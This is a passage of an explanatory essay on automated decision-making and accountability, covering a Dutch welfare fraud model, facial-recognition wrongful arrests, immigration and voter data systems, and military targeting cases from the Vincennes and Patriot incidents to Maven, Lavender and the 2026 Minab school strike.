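Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model was trained on past cases and calculated a score from 15 pieces of information. An employee would investigate each application it flagged. A wrongly flagged applicant would face an intrusive check, but the flag alone would not stop a payment. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among them.

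The model's first tests showed bias against applicants from migrant backgrounds. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the bias shrank. According to the register, the bias analysis had gone well for almost all the sensitive characteristics tested, including age, country of birth and nationality. The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023.

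MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on the pilot. They reported, in an account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that some bias remained in live use, including against women. The model now also wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, the reverse of the original problem. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

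The training data was part of the difficulty because officials had chosen which past applications to investigate. A pilot also contains few confirmed errors by women or any other group, so the measured bias can vary widely between samples. Correcting for one characteristic may shift mistakes onto people who share another.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes expect more from inspecting a system before launch. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, they studied a fraud score that Rotterdam had used and dropped, which disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted the bias in advance by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Amsterdam did check its model in advance and found one bias, but it missed others until it tried the model on real applicants. It deserves credit for running a trial and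 being prepared to accept failure, which neither Michigan nor the Australian government did.

### Arrests after a face match

American police forces usually tell officers that a face match is only a lead. But a match often gives detectives a name when they have nothing else, and later steps in the investigation can repeat any mistake the software made.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo with a poor image of a man stealing watches. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the software had already selected a man who resembled the thief. Detroit paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit in June 2024. The city also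 agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, and that it would audit earlier cases.

Other forces are not bound by that agreement. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, sued several agencies in June 2026 over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update reports in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* that the facial recognition search gave a similarity score of 93%. The ACLU, the civil liberties group representing him, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that police concealed evidence of his innocence when they applied for a warrant.

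The ACLU of Florida says the application left out that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant involved, that Dillon had told police he had never been to the town, and that a search of number plate records had not placed his car anywhere near it. One automated system had therefore produced evidence against the result of another. Prosecutors dropped the charge. These are Dillon's allegations, and the agencies have yet to answer them at a trial.

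Jalil Richardson says he spent more than 50 days in a Jacksonville jail after police mistook him for a car thief. Prosecutors dropped his case after he produced time sheets that put him at work in North Carolina, Common Dreams reports. The Jacksonville sheriff's office disputed the description of the arrest as an AI error and called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox". The same report mentions Beau Burgess, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested in 2025 after a reported match. In June 2025, a Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

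The toolbox defence is sound when the other tools are independent of the match and someone uses them. A time sheet or a phone record can rule a suspect out, but Richardson had to supply that evidence himself, from jail. A judge also can't test a match that the police don't disclose. The ACLU says Maryland police hid their reliance on a match when they sought a warrant for a woman who then spent six months in jail. It counted her as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way.

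Fourteen known cases is a small number for a technology that police have used for two decades, and departments can point to many crimes it has helped to solve. But other cases may not have come to light. Police forces also rarely publish how many searches they run or how many end in an arrest, so nobody can calculate how often a match leads to the wrong person.

### Old records, new uses

The next two systems mainly retrieve information, but officials have applied them to people who gave it for another purpose.

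In January 2026, 404 Media's *ELITE* reported on a tool that the software company Palantir was building for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. The tool shows potential targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, and Fortune (2026) notes that these include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

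Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered Fortune's questions about how agents use the tool. In court, the government has defended its use of health records by citing an immigration statute that requires federal agencies to share what they know about the identity and location of noncitizens. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to pooling government records in one searchable system.

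The confidence score estimates whether somebody lives at an address, not whether the law allows ICE to deport them, and it gives no information about the neighbours. Agents still choose where to go and whom to stop, so the map doesn't make the decision by the test of what happens if nobody acts. But if agents pick a street because it has many markers, everyone who lives there is more likely to face questions, including citizens who don't appear in any dossier. Patients who gave a clinic their address could hardly have foreseen this, and they have no obvious way to correct an entry they don't know about.

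The second system, SAVE, began in the 1980s to help officials check whether an immigrant qualified for a benefit. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it so that states could upload whole voter lists and search by Social Security number. Homeland Security has defended the change as a way to keep noncitizens off the rolls. *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that states had run the data of tens of millions of voters through it by June 2026. The judge ruled on 22 June.

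Checking voters is harder than checking benefit applicants, because a much smaller share of them are noncitizens. Suppose a state has 5,000,000 registered voters, of whom 1,000 are not citizens, and the system finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags one citizen in a thousand. It will flag about 5,000 citizens, five for every noncitizen. Such mistakes are most likely for immigrants who have become citizens, since Social Security records may still list them as noncitizens.

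The consequences for a wrongly flagged voter depend on state procedure. In Texas, a voter whose citizenship is in doubt gets a letter and has 30 days to send proof. If the letter goes to an old address, the county cancels the registration, and the voter may not find out until the next election.

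## What do computers decide in military targeting?

A Texan whom a computer wrongly flags as a noncitizen has 30 days to answer a letter, whereas someone whom an armed force wrongly lists as a target gets no notice. Because no appeal can undo a strike, armed forces require people to check targets at several points, but software now does much of the work that those people are supposed to check.

### From a sighting to a strike

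Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for the US armed forces, describes it as a cycle that runs from the commander's aims to an assessment of the damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, lists the tasks in this cycle that AI tools now perform or assist. The table combines the two sources.

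| Step | What software can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and identification | Label objects in images, combine sensor reports, track movement | Judge what the object is and who is there |
| Nomination | Store the file on each candidate, sort and rank candidates | Check the candidate against the commander's aims and the law, then put it forward |
| Choice of weapon | Predict damage, match targets with available units, estimate harm to civilians | Choose among the options and review the estimates |
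| Approval | Present the ranked list | Accept, change or reject it |
| Strike | Pass on orders, keep track of the target | Confirm that the target is still valid and order the attack |
| Damage assessment | Analyse images and reports, suggest further strikes | Judge whether the attack achieved its aim and whom it harmed |

Suppose analysts suspect that an enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse. They open an electronic folder on the building and add what they know about it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse becomes a candidate target. A board then checks whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. Schools, hospitals and religious sites normally belong on a separate no-strike list. Intelligence agencies may also review a doubtful target, but the manual makes this optional because the agencies couldn't review every one.

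Specialists next enter the building's size, shape and hardness, and the height and angle of the attack, into a model to predict how many weapons of a given type would be needed to destroy it. Trained staff follow a standard method to estimate the risk to civilians, but the manual says that the decision to strike must not be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

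The commander approves a ranked list, which may contain more targets than the available forces can attack. Staff draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. The warehouse is one entry on that list, so the commander depends on the people and software that filled its folder.

This is deliberate targeting, which armed forces use when they have time to put a target in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets they find too late to include in the plan, such as a missile launcher that appears during the fighting. The difference is one of timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against treating it as a difference between fixed and mobile targets. The same legal standards apply to both kinds of targeting. But the joint manual accepts that staff may know less about a dynamic target before an attack, and an aircraft that carries both sensors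 and weapons can complete most of the steps itself with a much shorter approval process.

Software that proposes bombing a warehouse is decision support if the attack requires a person's approval, however persuasive the proposal. In automatic mode, some air defence systems instead select an incoming object and fire at it unless an operator stops them, because a person might react too slowly to a volley of missiles.

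### The airliner that Aegis tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use. But Captain Will Rogers had heard that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

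The misidentification began with a radio signal. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. An operator selected the plane on the screen, but the device that read identification codes kept receiving signals from near the airport as the plane flew away. The device picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported the airliner as an F-14.

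A second crew member then reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they already expect. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the crew member's report without checking the console in front of him, and said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

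Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell from the desks. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air. The correct altitude was available on nearby consoles, but the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

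Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that knowing the aircraft's true altitude would have changed the outcome. The aircraft was flying towards the ship from a partly military airfield, had not answered warnings, and could have attacked even from its true altitude. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so people still had to make that judgement. He recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

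The investigators recommended no discipline. A general issued the air-warfare officer a letter of censure anyway, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

### The aircraft that Patriot misread

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, was used to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot crew believed that the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide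 whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had probably lost power, though it seemed to the airmen to be working. The Patriot battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was operating on its own because of a problem with its communications equipment. The British inquiry also blamed the criteria by which Patriot classified targets, the rules for opening fire, and the crew's training. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. US Central Command agreed, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

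Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The three groups were probably all relying on Patriot's classification, so their agreement may have added little evidence.

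The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and almost certainly destroyed them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even this low error rate meant that two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against its own side. Welfare checks have the same problem because fraud is rare.

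The board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control. The army also tried to make them more vigilant. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led that effort, reflects on what it taught him.

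A crew in the middle of an engagement can't know whether to trust the computer more, as the Vincennes case alone might suggest, or less, as the Patriot case alone might suggest. It needs a second, independent source of evidence and time to look at it. The board found that Patriot batteries often lacked such a source because the air defence systems of the army, navy and air force shared much less data than people assumed.

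### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower task of finding objects in drone video, because the Pentagon had more footage than its analysts could watch. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, says this was hard, partly because an object might cover only three pixels. Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles". Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the software couldn't, and the "people" category did not distinguish fighters from children.

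Even when software labels an object correctly, a person may still have to judge whether to attack it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander had to judge who was inside, and ordered an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

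Google worked on Maven but did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, the company behind ICE's address map, then built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. According to Manson, the algorithms improved while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment after the 2022 invasion. In one case, the Americans told Ukrainian forces about what they had identified as a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. US officials called such locations "points of interest" rather than targets because they didn't want their country to count as a direct participant in the war. On this view, the United States was supplying information and Ukraine was making the decision.

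Maven now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other reports on one map. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it can then identify the friendly unit in the best position to attack and suggest a route and a weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems and could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. Maven began with the first two of the four stages of automation, acquiring and analysing information, and now also helps to select an action and pass on the order.

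RUSI describes Maven as a platform that hosts many tools, automated to different degrees, so it would be misleading to picture a single AI that turns raw data into approved targets. One of the tools has reportedly been a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a written request. Klare reports that Anthropic's model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders could ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer".

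Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government responded by barring the company from military work, and the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. RUSI expected the separation to be slow, because the military would have to disentangle staff and expertise as well as software.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes partly to AI. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary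 that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

"Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, suggested the weapon or only displayed a dot on a map, so these figures don't show how many targets a computer chose. US commands also keep databases of possible targets in peacetime for their war plans, and many of the first thousand targets were probably already listed before the war began.

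Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person using the software did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the comparison may leave out work that others had already done. If his figures are right, a person working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes for each target.

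Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. Saving time on sorting could leave people more time to check. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time for review and that mistakes will follow. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. A faster system also can't make an outdated target folder accurate, and early US findings link this problem to the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

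Speed is also a limited measure of success. According to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the military had used up most of its target list. The war was still going on in November.

### Gospel and Lavender

The sharpest dispute over what such software decides concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The army's own website described the same basic function, saying that Gospel produced recommendations for human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

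In April 2024, +972 published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli military system for identifying people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It compared people with known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, using signs such as being in a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

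According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90% were correct. Commanders then approved general use of the list, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants even by the army's definition.

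An officer said that when the army broadened that definition, the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers. As with the 70-point threshold in the housing office, somebody had to choose where the category ended. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior suspect to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Such a fixed allowance would be close to the numerical rule that the American manual forbids.

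The army rejected this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers weighed the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike.

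These positions are partly compatible, because the army was describing what the software contained and the officers were describing what happened after it produced a name. A database can supply names to a careful investigation or a hurried one. But they contradict each other on whether the software made predictions, and there is some evidence against the army on this point. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in the army's signals intelligence unit described a tool that found dangerous people by their similarity to known ones. He also said that people, not the machine, made the decisions.

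On either account, no attack went ahead unless a person approved it. The accounts differ on whether that person had the information and time to refuse. If analysts went back to the original intelligence and regularly removed names, Lavender was an aid to retrieval, or at most decision support. If they spent 20 seconds confirming a man's sex, they were in much the same position as the Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal for a student grant. Figures on how many names the analysts rejected and how long they spent on each would be strong evidence, but the army has not published them. The officers' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records.

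## Why was the school in Minab struck, and who has answered for it?

The error in Minab, a city in southern Iran, was a single entry in a US target database that recorded a primary school as part of a naval base.

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike came at 10.45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, one hour into the war, according to the provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International UK. Munitions experts judged that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate it. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible.

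Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, or at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, including 120 children. Bloomberg reported at least 123 children killed, according to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026). The lower counts agree on roughly 120 children but imply at least twice as many adult deaths as Iran reported. Iran shut down the internet on the day of the attack, which kept Amnesty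 from speaking directly to witnesses or families.

### How a school stayed in the database

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack.

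At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff later reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

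That official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both systems, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

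Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, produced the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also found that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. If the dates are right, even the old image should have shown a separate school, and somebody either failed to look closely or didn't compare it with an earlier one.

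The military had several chances to catch the mistake. Its lawyers can examine the target list that Central Command keeps in peacetime, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before an attack. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, could not establish whether anyone had asked for this comparison. Intelligence agencies can also vet targets, but this step is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

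In the most damaging report, three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the software staff use to develop targets. The software had flagged some of the intelligence on Iran as badly out of date and in need of verifying again. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", because the commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. This is the reverse of automation bias, because people with the authority to stop overruled the computer's warnings.

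### The staff who were no longer there

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian casualties, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. It later hired about 166 people to carry out the plan. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

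Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible for Minab, where a map of civilian buildings should have included a school with a website. But the false entry remained throughout the programme's three years, so even a full team might not have found it in time.

### What part did AI play?

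In the first weeks, officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. They reasoned that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list long before the war. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could find the school, which Reuters had found in Iranian business listings.

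*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September account, which gave software a larger role. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry described a chain of failures: old intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target.

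These accounts can be reconciled. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years, since before Project Maven began in 2017, so AI can't have been the origin of the false record. Maven could still have taken that record, ranked it highly and presented it to planners who assumed that somebody had checked it. In that case, Albergotti's sources would be right about where the error started, and Bloomberg's would be right about how it led to the strike.

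It is less clear how firmly to believe that Maven recommended the site. Bloomberg's sources apparently knew what the inquiry had found, which gives them an advantage over people who spoke in March, but they are anonymous and the text of the inquiry is secret. "Recommended" could mean that Maven picked the site out of thousands or only that it displayed a site already on Central Command's list. Reports that the language model Claude helped to suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day don't establish that it suggested this one. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. US procedure makes that very likely, but it doesn't show how much that person knew.

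Even if Maven had only helped staff work faster, the speed would have mattered. US forces struck roughly a thousand targets on the first day, so a target list that was 99.9% correct would still have contained about one wrong entry. Planners who handle ten times as many targets from the same database will pass on ten times as many of its mistakes, unless they also do ten times as much checking.

### Should the institution take the blame?

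Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that asking about AI's involvement distracts from a process that was already defective. Crootof accepts that AI can magnify old errors and add new ones, and that a human reviewer doesn't solve this. But the military knew how to reduce such errors. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof blames the leaders who then scrapped the resulting policies.

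In Crootof's view, nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully, and a state isn't responsible under international law without a wrongful act. After an accident, these two rules leave victims with no right to payment and commanders with little incentive to learn. Crootof proposes a mechanism to compensate civilians without requiring proof of a crime first.

Crootof wrote in April, before the reports about bypassed warnings and Maven's recommendation. Those reports don't weaken Crootof's main argument, since the Pentagon chose the software, the deadline and the number of reviewers. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to treating AI as a separate source of error, and suggests that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. This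 view is compatible with blaming the institution, but it makes the choice of software part of the fault.

A greater difficulty is that "the Pentagon" is a very large organisation to hold responsible. One of Bovens's ways of dealing with the problem of many hands is to treat an organisation as a single body, which suits a database that hundreds of people neglected over a decade. It suits the bypassed warnings less well because, if CNN's sources are right, particular senior commanders knew that the data was old and went ahead, and an inquiry could ask each of them why.

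### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The military had most of the basic facts by then. Within a week, the first two stages of its standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States hit the school.

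The formal investigation began in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike. The Pentagon said it had assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it did not name. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command, whose officers had prepared the strike, has held it since.

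An official told CNN that the delay occurred because investigators had to look further, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. CNN's other sources complained that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA reviews all the intelligence. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The official has a point, since the DIA supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work, but this doesn't explain why Congress can't read the inquiry.

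About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump would not commit to releasing anything. He accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

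Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that on 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission can't punish anyone. Its conclusion conflicts with the description of the strike as an innocent accident. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

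Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated comparison with public maps might well have shown that the target was a school. But the older software had already produced warnings, so another alert will help only if commanders must resolve it before approving the target.

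### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake 27 years earlier. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error in testimony to the House intelligence committee on 22 July 1999. The CIA had nominated the target and knew its street address but not its coordinates. An officer estimated the position from the numbering on parallel streets, a map-reading technique that gives only an approximate location. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, but none of the databases that reviewers consulted had its correct position. Reviewers therefore found no conflict, and no later step exposed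 the mistake. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the bombing went ahead.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. By then the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

| | Belgrade | Minab |
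|---|---|---|
| Bad location data | Estimated position for the target, wrong position for the embassy | School still recorded as part of a base |
| Doubt raised before the strike | An officer's warnings to colleagues | An analyst's 2019 note and alerts in the software |
| Detailed official explanation in public | Within 11 weeks | None by late October 2026 |
| Discipline | One dismissal and six reprimands after 11 months | None announced |
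| Compensation | $32.5 million | None announced |

The Belgrade bombing shows that this kind of error can happen without AI. People using maps and telephones made it, and their reviews failed for much the same reason, because the reviewers trusted a database that was wrong. Tenet was able to describe the chain of contributors publicly within three months, which weakens any claim that a long chain makes explanation impossible. The payments required no finding that anyone had committed a crime, and Crootof wants roughly the same for other victims.

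The comparison can't isolate the effect of the software, because the cases differ in too many other ways. China was a nuclear power at peace with the United States, which wanted good relations with it, while Iran was the enemy in a continuing war. A different president was in office. The supply agency's headquarters was also the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign, so investigators knew where to begin. The school was one entry on a very long list, and it may be harder to find the person who should have questioned it. Software could have made that search harder by increasing the number of targets, or easier if it recorded who dismissed each warning.

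The CIA took 11 months to discipline anyone over the Belgrade bombing, so punishments over Minab may still come. The lack of an explanation is harder to excuse, because investigators reportedly gave Central Command their first account within two months of the strike.

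## Are automated decisions better than the human ones they replace?

The officers who marked the wrong building in Belgrade did so without AI. People also misjudge prisoners and fall asleep at the wheel, so a fair assessment of an automated system compares its errors with those of the people who would otherwise decide.

### Formulas against experts

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts and by formulas of the same outcomes, such as success in training or on parole. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 and the experts in eight, with little difference in the other 65.

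Many of these formulas were very simple, and much of their advantage came from consistency. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 psychologists had made of 861 patients from personality test scores. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge, but they applied the psychologist's usual rule every time.

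Fatigue may be one reason that people don't decide similar cases alike. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The approval rate fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then recovered after a meal break. Critics found that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to be heard last before a break, so the study probably overstates the effect of fatigue.

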